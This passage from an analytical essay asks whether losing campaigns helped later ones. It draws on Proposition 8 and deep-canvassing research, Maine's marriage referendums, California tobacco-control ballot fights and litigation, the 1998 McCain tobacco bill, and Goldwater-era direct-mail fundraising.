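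He also concluded that the defeat was worse than it looked. The campaign's pollsters had asked people how they would vote and then whether they meant to end same-sex marriage, and the answers often didn't match. David Caldwell, who worked on the report, explained the arithmetic to skeptical readers of Burroway's blog. About 875,000 opponents of same-sex marriage voted No and 650,000 supporters voted Yes, so the No side gained a net 225,000 votes by mistake. Moving those votes to the Yes side would widen the margin by 450,000, to roughly a million, for a true division of about 54 to 46.

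These findings rest on polls and timing. Parents moved toward the ban when the ads began, which is good evidence that the ads persuaded them, but nobody randomly assigned the ads. Matt Foreman, a former head of the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force, had already offered another explanation in *California's Proposition 8* (Foreman 2009). He thought the movement had always faced a hard fight, since minorities rarely win votes on their rights and a short campaign can do little to change opinions on marriage. Fleischer's figures can support either view. If 5 percent of voters moved toward the ban in the last six weeks and supporters of same-sex marriage ended with 46 percent, they had started with about 51 percent. A better campaign might have kept that majority, but it was narrow.

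In the movement's next vote, in Maine in 2009, opponents used the same message about children, under the same political consultant, Frank Schubert, and Burroway judged the response "weak to nonexistent." The polls that might have warned Maine's campaign already existed, but Fleischer didn't publish his analysis until nine months after the vote.

The report was more useful to people deciding whether to try again in California. Many supporters assumed that such a narrow defeat would be easy to reverse. In a statement called "Prepare to Prevail," the ACLU of Southern California and its allies had argued for building a wider coalition before returning to the ballot, and Fleischer's estimate of a million-vote gap strengthened their case. The movement did not return to the ballot, and couples in California regained the right to marry through the courts in 2013.

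### How canvassers developed deep canvassing

After the vote, canvassers from what is now the Los Angeles LGBT Center visited the homes of people who had voted for Proposition 8 to find out what would change their minds. According to the team's description on Idealist's *Vote For Equality*, it held more than 12,000 of these conversations in Los Angeles County. They led to the method called deep canvassing. The team said it persuaded 15 to 20 percent of the voters it canvassed, but that figure comes from its own evaluation.

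An ordinary canvasser delivers a few arguments and moves on. A deep canvasser spends about ten minutes at the door and does much less of the talking. The version that the Los Angeles team took to Miami in 2015, for conversations about transgender people, went as follows:

1. The canvasser tells the voter that the issue may come to a vote, asks for an opinion and asks the reasons for it.
2. The canvasser shows a short video with arguments from both sides and explains what "transgender" means. Canvassers who are transgender say so.
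3. The canvasser asks about a time when other people judged the voter for being different.
4. The two of them discuss how that experience might resemble a transgender person's.
5. The canvasser asks whether the conversation has changed the voter's mind, and if so how.

Canvassers do not argue with hostile remarks or show disapproval. The idea is that people will think harder about a view they have worked out aloud than about one a stranger has recited to them.

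The team wanted an outside evaluation, but the first one was retracted. In December 2014 *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia. They reported that one conversation with a gay canvasser could raise support for same-sex marriage for nine months. Campaigners in Ireland's marriage referendum took the study as a model. In May 2015 David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow showed that the data looked fabricated, and the survey company LaCour claimed to have used said it hadn't done the work. Green asked for a retraction, and *Science* retracted the paper that month. After more than six years of conversations, the team still had no sound evidence that they worked. LaCour denied inventing the data but said that the originals no longer existed, according to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice,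 study says*. Fleischer, by then running the canvassing program, told LAist that his team was "shocked and disheartened."

### What the trials found

Broockman and Kalla (2016) supplied the first good evidence. Miami-Dade's county commission had just passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and local activists feared a repeal campaign. The researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters, inviting them to take what looked like an unrelated series of surveys. Of the 1,825 who completed the first survey, they assigned 913 to a doorstep conversation about transgender people and 912 to one about recycling. People who answer the door to strangers may differ from those who don't, so the recycling visits let the researchers compare two groups who had all opened their doors. In total, 501 people did, and they received follow-up surveys from three days to three months later.

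The conversations made people about ten points warmer toward transgender people on a "feeling thermometer," a standard survey scale, compared with the 8.5 points by which Americans' feelings toward gay men and lesbians had warmed between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted for the full three months and appeared among both Democrats and Republicans. Contrary to LaCour's claim about gay canvassers, canvassers did not have to be transgender to be effective.

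The evidence on the law itself was weaker. In the first two follow-ups, the groups supported it equally. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender," so they registered a plan to define it starting with the six-week survey. With the definition, people who had the conversation were 0.36 points more favorable than the recycling group on a seven-point scale. Broockman and Kalla then showed everyone an attack ad from a campaign elsewhere. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained and was still 0.30 points at three months. This result was directly relevant to California, where ads had drawn supporters away, although one ad in an online survey is a much gentler test than six weeks of television.

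Larger trials found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman 2019) reports trials in which canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven places about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. The conversations shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations in person and 0.04 by phone, compared with 0.16 in Miami. These averages include people who opened the door or picked up the phone and then declined to talk. In the immigration trial, voters were randomly assigned to a conversation that combined arguments with an exchange of stories, one with the same arguments but no stories, or one on an unrelated subject. The first group strongly supported 33 percent of the pro-immigrant policies on average, compared with 29 percent for the third, and some effect remained about four and a half months later. The conversations without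 stories had no detectable effect.

Researchers have since found that parts of the method may be unnecessary. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) reports three field studies that dropped the questions about the voter's own experience. Hearing a story about someone from the other group worked just as well without them. In *Listen for a change?*, an experiment with 1,485 people, careful nonjudgmental listening made participants like the canvasser more but did not make the canvasser's story more persuasive. The Los Angeles team seems to have developed a method that works before anyone knew which steps mattered.

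How long the effects last also varies. Brock‐Petroshius and Gilens, in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti‐Carceral Attitudes?*, tried the method on jail policy and found gains after a week, but these held up poorly after a counter-message and at six months. Chatbots may make the conversations cheaper, but early results are modest. One experiment, *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, found slightly lower prejudice five weeks later. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, found a positive effect on attitudes to transgender people, but so many participants dropped out that the true effect could be zero.

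The Proposition 8 loss led to a useful technique that has spread to causes unrelated to marriage. It also produced a group of people who could teach that technique. In 2012 the Los Angeles LGBT Center sent 11 of its staff to Minnesota for many weeks to share what they had learned with the campaign against a marriage ban there, according to its *2012 Annual Report* (2012). That campaign won, but none of these trials concerned marriage, so they don't show how much the conversations contributed to the victory.

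### Maine, 2009 and 2012

Maine came closest to holding the same vote twice. In May 2009 the legislature and governor legalized same-sex marriage, and opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum. That November, voters repealed the law with 52.9 percent of the vote, before any couple had married under it. Supporters gathered signatures to put same-sex marriage back on the ballot in 2012, and 52.7 percent voted for it, up from 47.1 percent in 2009.

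Supporters in Maine chose to hold a second vote when they could have waited, as supporters in California did, so they would have been responsible for a second defeat. Minnesota, Maryland and Washington also voted on marriage that November, but in those states opponents had put the question on the ballot.

EqualityMaine, the state's main gay rights group, helped lead the 2009 and 2012 campaigns under the same director, Betsy Smith, and its canvassers kept talking to voters about marriage in the years between. A list of supporters from 2009 would have been a useful start in a state this small, though some of it would have been out of date. Freedom to Marry describes the 2012 field campaign as one of the movement's most aggressive, but its history gives no count of the staff and volunteers who came back or of the voter records that were still usable. The main evidence that local capacity carried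 over is that the same organization helped lead both campaigns.

The evidence is better for changes at the national level. After the losses in California and Maine, the movement's funders and other groups asked Wolfson to turn Freedom to Marry from a small strategy center into a full campaign organization. Its budget grew sevenfold between 2010 and 2014, to more than $13 million. Wolfson hired Marc Solomon, who had led the successful defense of same-sex marriage in Massachusetts and then worked on California's recovery from Proposition 8. The two defeats persuaded people to fund the organization, but some of the skill it hired came from the victory in Massachusetts. In 2012 Freedom to Marry put more than $5 million into the four state campaigns and shared research and advice among them.

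The losses also changed the movement's argument. Thalia Zepatos, who directed the message work, and the pollster Lisa Grove reviewed more than 85 sets of research data from state marriage campaigns, most of which had lost. One Oregon poll had asked voters why couples like them got married, and 74 percent said for love and commitment. When asked why same-sex couples got married, only 37 percent gave that answer, while 42 percent said rights and benefits and 22 percent didn't know. For years the movement had told voters about the legal rights marriage would bring, and many voters in the middle had concluded that gay couples wanted something different from marriage than they did.

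The new campaigns therefore presented couples who wanted to marry for the usual reasons. They also used what Evan Wolfson and Kevin Nix, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, call trusted supporters, such as clergy, family members and firefighters, who made it easier for undecided people to change their minds. This fits the finding in the immigration trial that stories persuaded people and arguments alone did not. Wolfson had asked for something close to this in 2004, but the movement needed eight more years, and an organization with the money to study its defeats, to act on his criticism.

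### How much did losing help in Maine?

These changes may not explain Maine's 5.6-point swing, because support for same-sex marriage was rising nationally fast enough to account for all of it. In *Washington Post*/ABC News polling cited by Wolfson and Nix, support rose from 38 percent of Americans in 2004 to about 59 percent a decade later. That is 2.1 points a year, or 6.3 points in three years. Freedom to Marry's longer series, from 27 percent in 1996 to 63 percent in 2015, gives 1.9 points a year, or 5.7 points in three.

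The electorate had also changed. About 569,000 people voted on marriage in 2009, an off year, and about 708,000 in 2012, when Barack Obama was running for re-election and had endorsed same-sex marriage. Presidential elections draw more young voters, who were more likely to support same-sex marriage. But higher turnout alone probably did not decide the result. If everyone from 2009 had voted the same way again, about 76 percent of the additional 139,000 voters would have had to vote in favor to produce the 2012 total. If a more plausible 60 percent of them had voted in favor, support would have reached 49.6 percent and the measure would have failed.

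The table shows how much is left to attribute to the campaign under several assumptions. "Half the national pace" means one point a year. The last row applies that rise to the 2009 voters and assumes the additional voters were 60 percent in favor.

| Assumption | Expected support in 2012 | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| National trend, 2.1 points a year | 53.4% | −0.7 points |
| National trend, 1.9 points a year | 52.8% | −0.1 points |
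| Half the national pace | 50.1% | 2.6 points |
| No change of opinion, additional voters 60% in favor | 49.6% | 3.1 points |
| Half the national pace, additional voters 60% in favor | 52.0% | 0.7 points |

The best single estimate is that the national trend can explain all of the swing. If opinion in Maine moved more slowly than elsewhere, the trend could leave up to about three points unexplained, which would have mattered because the measure passed by only 38,000 votes. These figures are rough because they rely on national polls rather than votes, and in California supporters lost several points once the ads began. If the new message stopped that from happening again in Maine, it may have decided the election without producing any gain beyond the trend. The trend itself may also result partly from years of public campaigning, including the losing campaigns, in which case subtracting it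 removes part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

Doorstep conversations alone are unlikely to have decided the 2012 vote, judging by the effect measured in the immigration canvassing trial. Conversations in that trial raised the average share of policies that people supported at all by 2.2 percentage points. Reversing the marriage result would have required about 19,000 people to change their votes. If marriage conversations had changed votes at the trial's rate, the campaign would have needed nearly 870,000 of them, more than the number of people who voted. At the 15 to 20 percent that the Los Angeles team claimed, roughly 95,000 to 127,000 would have been enough. Opinions on marriage may, however, have been easier to move than opinions on immigration.

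Obama won about 56 percent of the vote in both Washington State and Maine in 2012. Washington approved same-sex marriage that year with 53.7 percent, a point more than Maine, although its voters had never defeated a marriage measure. They had upheld a broad domestic partnership law in 2009, so the movement there had already won a more modest fight. The movement also won in Maryland and Minnesota, where it had not lost a marriage vote either. North Carolina, a more conservative state, had approved a ban in May 2012 with 61 percent, so where the vote took place still mattered a great deal.

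Losing in 2009 thus gave Maine no visible advantage over states that had not lost. But all four campaigns drew on the money, research and advice that Freedom to Marry had assembled after the defeats in California and Maine. If those defeats helped, Washington benefited about as much as Maine did.

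## Tobacco control: failed ballot measures, lawsuits and a federal bill

Like Maine's marriage campaigners, California's nonsmoking activists lost a statewide vote and soon tried again. They lost the second vote by the same margin, then used their supporter list to campaign in cities, where they began to win. Meanwhile, smokers lost in court for four decades, and in 1998 health groups lost a major bill in Congress. Lawsuits later forced the cigarette companies to publish millions of pages of their files, which show what the winning side privately thought of these campaigns.

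### Propositions 5 and 10

*Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000) is the fullest account of the California votes. Stanton Glantz, a heart researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, took part in many of the events and is not neutral, but the book relies heavily on the industry's own memos and polls.

In the 1970s two lawyers, Paul Loveday and Peter Hanauer, led the Berkeley branch of a loose network called Group Against Smoking Pollution. In April 1977 they persuaded Berkeley's city council to vote 9–0 to require nonsmoking sections in restaurants. A similar state bill died in committee, so they put Proposition 5 on the November 1978 ballot. It would have banned smoking in public places unless the law exempted them, and required partitions between smokers and nonsmokers in offices and restaurants. Early polls, including the tobacco industry's, showed voters favoring it three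 to one.

The industry's pollster looked for an argument that would change this by asking people how they would vote if the measure cost taxpayers various amounts. Support was 71 percent at $500,000, 54 percent at $5 million and 41 percent at $20 million. Consultants then produced an estimate of $43 million. Nearly half was for no-smoking signs in state buildings, at $27.50 each, when hardware stores sold them for less than a dollar. The consultants had also calculated the square root of 207.2 million as 14.4 million instead of 14.4 thousand, which made the bill for signs a thousand times too large. Someone leaked the poll and the estimates, and Loveday and Glantz called press conferences to expose the error, but few reporters could follow the mathematics. Ed Grefe, a vice president of Philip Morris, later said the mistake was irrelevant because a campaign that is arguing about the size of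 a cost has already lost.

Proposition 5 failed with 54 percent against. The companies had spent $6.4 million, ten times as much as its supporters.

Loveday swore he was finished with initiatives, but within weeks he was planning another. A consulting firm that had just won a famous property tax cut offered to run the campaign and raise the money by direct mail. It quit two months into the signature drive because supporters of clean air donated too little. The activists thought that failing to reach the ballot would be worse than losing, so they kept collecting signatures, including from people waiting in line for *The Empire Strikes Back*.

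The activists had learned from the first defeat. Proposition 10 dropped the partition requirement, limited what the state could spend on signs, and removed the exemption for rock concerts that the industry's radio ads had mocked. It started with slightly more support than Proposition 5, and the companies spent less to oppose it, only $2.7 million. It still lost in November 1980 by 54 percent to 46, the same margin as Proposition 5, though 1980 was a good year for opponents of regulation, which may have hidden some improvement.

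### Moving to the cities

A month later Loveday, Hanauer, Glantz and two others met in Hanauer's living room and gave up on statewide votes. They could not afford to answer the industry's advertising across California. But they had known since Berkeley that a city council would listen to organized residents.

They kept a mailing list of supporters from the two campaigns and used it to raise money. Chuck Mawson, a volunteer, quit his job selling computers to work full time, and the campaign's bookkeeper stayed on. One of the five, Ray Weisberg, promised to ask the American Cancer Society for seed money. They renamed the campaign organization Californians for Nonsmokers' Rights, and it became the vehicle that both statewide campaigns had lacked. The legal text was also reusable. In July 1981 the small town of Ukiah passed an ordinance almost identical to Proposition 10, and by May 1983 21 cities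 and counties had acted.

The next campaign was in San Francisco, where the Board of Supervisors voted 10 to 1 to make employers accommodate nonsmokers. The tobacco industry paid for a petition that forced a public vote on the ordinance, Proposition P, in November 1983. This time the activists made the companies' money the issue. They used a slogan telling the industry to "butt out" of the city, and volunteer lawyers pressed broadcasters to say who was really paying for the ads against the ordinance. When one television station agreed, the dispute became news. The ordinance survived by 1,259 votes.

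In a private report explaining the loss, the industry's campaign consultants called the other side well managed and more tightly focused than in 1978 and 1980. They also noted that the leaders of the Proposition 10 campaign lived in the Bay Area and could concentrate on 380,000 voters instead of 11 million. The report is unusually good evidence that experience from two defeats helped in a later fight, although consultants who have just lost have a reason to praise the winners.

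The spending figures show how little the outcome depended on the ratio between the two sides.

| Vote | Supporters spent | Industry spent | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 5, 1978 | $633,000 | $6.4 million | 10 to 1 | Lost, 46% in favor |
| Proposition 10, 1980 | $708,000 | $2.7 million | 4 to 1 | Lost, 46% in favor |
| Proposition P, San Francisco, 1983 | About $125,000 | Over $1 million | 8 to 1 | Won by 1,259 votes |
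| Proposition 99, 1988 | $1.6 million | $21.4 million | 13 to 1 | Won, 58% in favor |

In San Francisco the activists were outspent more heavily than in 1980. But they had about 33 cents for each registered voter, compared with about 6 cents in the statewide campaigns, and that was enough to get their message out.

The campaigners might have reached the same point sooner by going from Berkeley straight to the next city. The two statewide campaigns cost $1.34 million, more than ten times what they spent to win San Francisco. But the losses probably did speed up the local work, because it is hard to see how a group that Hanauer remembered as "grinding out leaflets" would have built a statewide list one town at a time, or raised that much money for a campaign in Ukiah.

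Loveday also believed that Proposition 5 had made nonsmokers' rights respectable. The industry's pollster found that 59 percent of voters thought secondhand smoke was harmful in 1983, up from 49 percent in 1978. But a national poll for the industry had found that this belief rose sharply in the four years before Proposition 5, and in 1981 a widely reported Japanese study linked lung cancer in nonsmoking wives to their husbands' smoking. Opinion would probably have changed without the ballot campaigns, though the industry's own advertising may have contributed by making millions of Californians think about other people's smoke.

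In 1984 the group became Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights and took the local strategy nationwide. By October 1988, 289 American cities and counties had workplace smoking ordinances, 158 of them in California. Kennedy, Gray and Ballweg (2021), writing from inside the organization, report in *Mobilizing to overcome tobacco industry interference in lawmaking* that it is still active. The local strategy also continues. Local governments have passed nearly 400 ordinances on flavored tobacco, about 80 percent of them in California or Massachusetts, according to *Tobacco policy coverage in California jurisdictions*.

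### Proposition 99

The movement's first big statewide victory came from people who had not lost before. In 1986 Gerald Meral, who ran a California environmental group, wanted to raise the cigarette tax by five cents a pack to pay for environmental programs. The state's lung and cancer charities joined him, and the plan grew into a tax of 25 cents, with a fifth of the proceeds going to smoking prevention. A bill to raise the tax died in committee without a vote in favor, so its supporters turned to the ballot.

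They asked the veterans of Propositions 5 and 10 to join the campaign, but the veterans declined. Hanauer said he had been "snake bitten twice." Glantz told the organizers they had no chance, then left for Vermont to write a statistics textbook. Two defeats had convinced the people who knew most about tobacco campaigns that a statewide vote was unwinnable, but that lesson was out of date by 1988.

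Some of the older movement's capacity did carry over to the Proposition 99 campaign. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights lent its mailing list and volunteer network, and Ken Masterton, who had managed the San Francisco campaign, ran the petition drive. The health charities supplied money and a trusted name, and hospitals contributed because the measure would give them a share of the tax. As in 1978, the industry found an effective argument. Its ads showed a police officer warning that the tax would lead to smuggling and a crime wave, and support fell from 72 percent in August to 58 percent in September. Then the campaign learned that the officer had a desk job and had played a killer in a Hollywood film. It sent clips from the film to television stations across the state, and the industry withdrew the ads. Proposition 99 passed with 58 percent of the vote.

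Glantz and Balbach credit the program it paid for with making tobacco use in California fall three times as fast. The share of adults who smoked fell from 22.7 percent in 1988 to 14.0 percent in 2006, according to *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement*. Smoking was also falling nationally, so the program deserves only part of the credit, and the defeats of 1978 and 1980 deserve a small part of the program's share.

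### The industry's answer

The cigarette companies also changed their strategy. As in Hawaii's marriage case, the main provocation was a victory for the other side. The companies had put up little fight against Minnesota's 1975 clean indoor air law, and they never again let such a law pass so easily. In 1986 the chairman of Brown & Williamson, a major cigarette maker, warned that the industry was beating state restrictions but could lose just as decisively "in bits and pieces" to city councils.

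The industry turned to preemption, meaning a law that stops lower levels of government from passing stricter ones. Activists were strong in the cities, so the industry wanted state legislatures, where it had more influence, to decide instead. A 1991 plan by the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, proposed a "reasonable" statewide smoking law for California that would override local ordinances. It also aimed to divert or eliminate the money from Proposition 99. Until then, the institute would fight city by city, with a budget that rose from $520,000 in 1991 to about $2.1 million in 1992. A proposal to extend this work nationwide called for local consultants who could recruit restaurant owners and union leaders, so that activists could no longer use the argument that had won in San Francisco, that only out-of-state companies objected.

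In California the plan mostly failed. Cities and counties passed or strengthened 195 clean-air ordinances between 1989 and the start of 1995, when a statewide smoke-free workplace law took effect. In 1994 voters rejected a ballot measure sponsored by the companies. Glantz called it a pro-tobacco law disguised as tobacco control, according to CancerNetwork's *New Tobacco Industry Strategy Appear Anti Tobacco UCSF Study Concludes*. The industry had more success moving tax money from prevention to medical care, because the state's doctors' association also wanted this.

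Preemption succeeded in other states. At its peak in the 1990s, more than 31 states had some form of it for tobacco, and 23 still did in March 2018, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*. When states later raised the age for buying tobacco to 21, seven of them added or widened preemption and none removed it, *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* reports. States have often acted only after many of their communities had, as *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* notes, so a ban on local ordinances can also hold back stronger state laws. A strategy that had succeeded in California therefore did some harm to activists in those states.

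### Smokers in court

Americans began suing cigarette companies over their illnesses in 1954, and for more than 40 years the industry boasted that it had never lost a case, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. Jurors tended to think smokers had made their own choice. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) points out that a 1965 law requiring health warnings on cigarette packs strengthened this defense, because the companies could say the smoker had been warned. The companies also fought every motion, so few plaintiffs' lawyers could afford a second case.

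Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman with lung cancer, sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died the next year. Through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side must hand over relevant documents, her lawyers obtained internal files on what the companies had known about smoking and disease. In 1988 they showed the jury some of these files, including a 1972 memo in which a Tobacco Institute official described the strategy of creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it." The jury awarded her widower $400,000, the first damages a jury had ordered a cigarette company to pay, but an appeals court threw out the award. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal labeling law blocked some claims about inadequate warnings but allowed claims that the companies had lied or conspired to hide the facts. The family dropped the case that year without having won any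 money, after their lawyers had spent a great deal of money on it.

Starting in 1994, 41 states and Puerto Rico sued the tobacco industry to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. The earlier defeats helped the states. Forty years of trials had shown that juries blamed smokers for choosing to smoke, and the companies could not make that argument against a state government. The lawyers in the Cipollone case had also shown that damaging files existed and that a jury would take them seriously.

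But most of the evidence came from elsewhere. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed Glantz thousands of pages that a paralegal had copied from Brown & Williamson, and he and his colleagues fought to publish them. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, then forced the companies to release millions more pages when they settled with his state in 1998. A second settlement that year required them to post their documents online, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*. Cipollone's case was a useful precedent, but the states would probably have sued without it, and the leak and Minnesota's persistence contributed more to the evidence they used.

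The files have stayed useful longer than a volunteer list would. They informed a federal judge's ruling in 2006 that the companies had committed 145 acts of racketeering, as Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022) recount in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*. In Depoorter's model, legal defeats are useful because the rulings anger the public. Cipollone's lawyers, however, got the documents before the jury reached a verdict, so a win would have revealed them too. A confidential settlement might have kept them secret. Reaching trial can therefore matter more than winning for anyone who sues partly to create a public record. Almost all of the benefit in this case went to people other than the family that bore the burden of the lawsuit.

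### The 1997 settlement and the McCain bill

The state lawsuits led the companies to negotiate. On 3 April 1997 the heads of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds met in secret with state attorneys general and trial lawyers at a Virginia hotel. Matthew Myers, general counsel of the recently founded National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, represented the health side, according to Shatenstein's review, *Smoke in their eyes*. The negotiators announced a deal on 20 June. As *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane, 1998) describes it, the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), give up outdoor advertising, and pay fines if smoking among minors did not fall by 60 percent in ten years. In return, Congress would end the states' suits and all class actions, in which many smokers sue together. Individuals could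 still sue, but they could not win punitive damages for past conduct, and a cap would limit the industry's total annual payments.

The Constitution limits how far Congress can restrict advertising, so the tobacco companies' consent to advertising restrictions was valuable. The companies said they would consent only in exchange for legal protection, and the health groups split over whether to accept.

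Myers thought the deal was a one-time chance. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, also wanted a federal law, but with stronger rules and higher taxes. Glantz and his allies rejected the deal. They wanted to bankrupt the industry and believed it would always get its way in Washington, so they preferred local and state action. One group picketed Myers's office with flyers that read "WANTED FOR SELLING OUT THE PUBLIC'S HEALTH," according to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001).

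Glantz had reason for distrust after his experience in California. In 1987 lobbyists for doctors, insurers, trial lawyers and tobacco companies wrote a deal on a restaurant napkin that gave the tobacco industry near immunity from lawsuits in the state, and the legislature passed it. But he had also underestimated Proposition 99, and he had opposed the state law that made California's bars smoke-free in 1998 because he expected legislators to give in to the industry. Years of losing at higher levels of government had probably made him and his allies too reluctant to try again at those levels.

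In the Senate, John McCain's bill began close to the 1997 deal and passed the Commerce Committee 19 to 1 in April 1998. The June version would have raised cigarette prices by about $1.10 a pack over five years. It still barred lawsuits over addiction and capped the industry's liability at $8 billion a year, but it had lost much of the promised legal protection. The companies turned against the bill as its cost rose and the protection shrank, and they ran what the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying effort. The bill died on 17 June, when a motion to end debate fell short of the 60 votes it needed. The vote was 57 to 42, as Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459* records.

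Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, concluded in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) that the "killing blows" came from leaders of his own tobacco control movement, according to Publishers Weekly. Washington Monthly describes the book as a vindication of Pertschuk's friend Myers. Shatenstein objects that it treats too lightly Myers's decision to negotiate in secret, which had cost him the trust of people he later needed. Glantz and Balbach say the industry and its allies killed the bill because Congress had strengthened its health measures.

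These explanations overlap. A bill with more protection for the companies might have won three more votes in the Senate, but it would have lost some it already had, and the House had not acted on any comparable bill. Pertschuk is right that the movement gave up a real chance of winning, but he overstates that chance.

### What survived until 2009

In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls the new agreement "much watered-down." The settlement brought the states about $200 billion and some limits on marketing, but the states could not give the FDA new powers. The agency had claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, and an appeals court rejected that claim two months after the McCain bill died. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 2000. The McCain bill would have made those rulings irrelevant,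 so its defeat left the agency without power over cigarettes until Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act in June 2009.

| | 1997 proposal | McCain bill, June 1998 | State settlement, November 1998 | 2009 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to companies | $368.5 billion over 25 years | About $1.10 a pack within five years | About $200 billion | Fees to pay for regulation |
| FDA authority | Yes, with hurdles to cutting nicotine | Yes | No | Yes, but it cannot ban cigarettes or remove all nicotine |
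| Lawsuits | Ended class actions, capped damages | Barred addiction claims, capped damages | Ended the states' own claims | Smokers remain free to sue |

Much of the 2009 law came from the failed bill. Voteview's summary of the 1998 text describes a new chapter of food and drug law for tobacco, a Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee, a rule against requiring prescriptions for cigarettes, and federal preemption of state product standards. All of these reappeared in 2009. Some of the same people were involved, too. Myers and his organization kept campaigning, and Henry Waxman, the congressman who had questioned tobacco executives at hearings in 1994, sponsored the new law in the House.

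This is a strong example of policy expertise surviving a defeat, but the bill also kept its old compromises when a friendlier Congress took it up. Glantz and colleagues complain that the terms dated from years when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and that supporters could have asked for more after the 2008 election. Philip Morris, which had decided in the 1990s that some kinds of federal regulation could serve its business, backed the law. As the market leader, it stood to gain from rules that froze the market. The law also gave the industry three nonvoting seats on the advisory committee.

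The opponents of immunity also benefited from the delay, because the 2009 law gave the FDA authority over tobacco without protecting the companies from lawsuits. The version of the McCain bill that Voteview summarizes would have barred most civil suits by governments, and so might have prevented the federal racketeering case filed in 1999.

The harm from the delay is harder to measure. In early 1998 Lawrence Summers, then deputy Treasury secretary, told senators that President Clinton's plan, with the same $1.10 price rise, would mean 3 million fewer young smokers by 2003 and about a million fewer premature deaths. The White House's *President Clinton Urges Congress to "Get the Job Done Now"* (1998) applied the estimate of a million deaths to the McCain bill and said it would save those lives "over the next five years." This was misleading, because the estimate counted teenagers who would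 otherwise start smoking in those five years and die of it decades later.

A million is also too high, because some of the bill's effects happened without it. The largest companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they settled with the states. Summers estimated that every 10 cents would prevent a little over 90,000 premature deaths, so the remaining 65 cents of the bill's increase would have prevented about 585,000. Even that is probably much too high. His estimate assumed that states would not raise their own tobacco taxes much, but many did. He also said that youth smoking showed no sign of declining, but the share of high school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 20 percent in 2007, close to the halving he had promised the plan would achieve in ten years.

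The bill might have reduced smoking further, though nobody can say by how much. Even if it would have prevented only a tenth of the estimated 585,000 premature deaths, its defeat led to nearly 60,000. The 2009 law came too late for teenagers who had started smoking in the meantime, and it lacked the price increase that Summers had expected to account for most of the reduction in smoking. Congress raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents that year in a separate law, to pay for children's health insurance.

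## Donor lists and staff from the Goldwater and Dean presidential campaigns

California's nonsmoking activists kept their mailing list from one campaign to the next because the same few people ran each one. A presidential campaign collects far more names, but if it loses it soon closes, and its lists, software and staff go to whoever claims them. Barry Goldwater, a conservative senator from Arizona, lost the 1964 election to Lyndon Johnson by 16 million votes. Howard Dean, a former governor of Vermont, began 2004 as the favorite for the Democratic nomination but won only his home state. Admirers credit Goldwater with preparing the way for Ronald Reagan, and Dean with doing the same for Barack Obama.

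### Goldwater's donors

Richard Nixon's 1960 campaign raised money from about 40,000 individuals. Goldwater's raised money from 650,000, according to Moriyama's *Empire of Direct Mail* (2022). The Goldwater campaign sent 15 million letters, which brought in $5.8 million, and left behind a list of 221,000 contributors.

Richard Viguerie, a young fundraiser, started a direct-mail firm that December with $4,000, which was his life savings according to ConservativeHQ's *The World of Richard Viguerie at 90*. The clerk of the House of Representatives kept files on everyone who had given Goldwater $50 or more. The public could read the files but not photocopy them, so Viguerie and several women he hired spent weeks copying 12,500 names and addresses by hand. He later said he "wouldn't be in business today" without them. By 1978 his firm had 300 employees, about 15 million names on magnetic tape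 and more than $15 million a year in revenue, and it raised money for conservative candidates and causes across the country.

The names he copied amounted to less than 6 percent of the campaign's own list, but they belonged to people who had already given a fair sum to a conservative. The Goldwater campaign had paid to find these donors, which is the expensive part of direct mail. Its letters had raised about 39 cents each. In 1968 the American Conservative Union, a new advocacy group, wrote to carefully selected lists, and more than 18 percent of recipients replied with an average of $8, or about $1.44 per letter.

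Other Goldwater veterans mailed the same donors as Viguerie, and in 1965 the American Conservative Union counted more than 2,700 organizations competing for the "conservative dollar." Moriyama attributes Viguerie's success to his angry, partisan letters. Fundraising by mail was already growing before the defeat. The Republican National Committee had started its own program for small donors in 1962, and it brought in over $1.2 million the next year. Conservatives would probably have built large donor lists anyway, though more slowly. The campaign would also have put the same names on file if Goldwater had won.

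The American Conservative Union owed more to the defeat itself. In October 1964 Robert Bauman, who chaired a conservative student group, expected Goldwater to lose and called Marvin Liebman, a political consultant, about forming an organization to carry on afterward. They began recruiting the day after the election. In August 1965 the group wrote to Goldwater's donors, although the Republican Party's new chairman had asked conservative groups to stop raising money separately. Its leaders were reluctant to let members form local chapters because they feared the chapters would drift into local politics. One supporter in Pennsylvania complained that members needed something to do "besides write checks." The group kept many of the campaign's donors but made little use of its volunteers.

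### Reagan and the cost of the landslide

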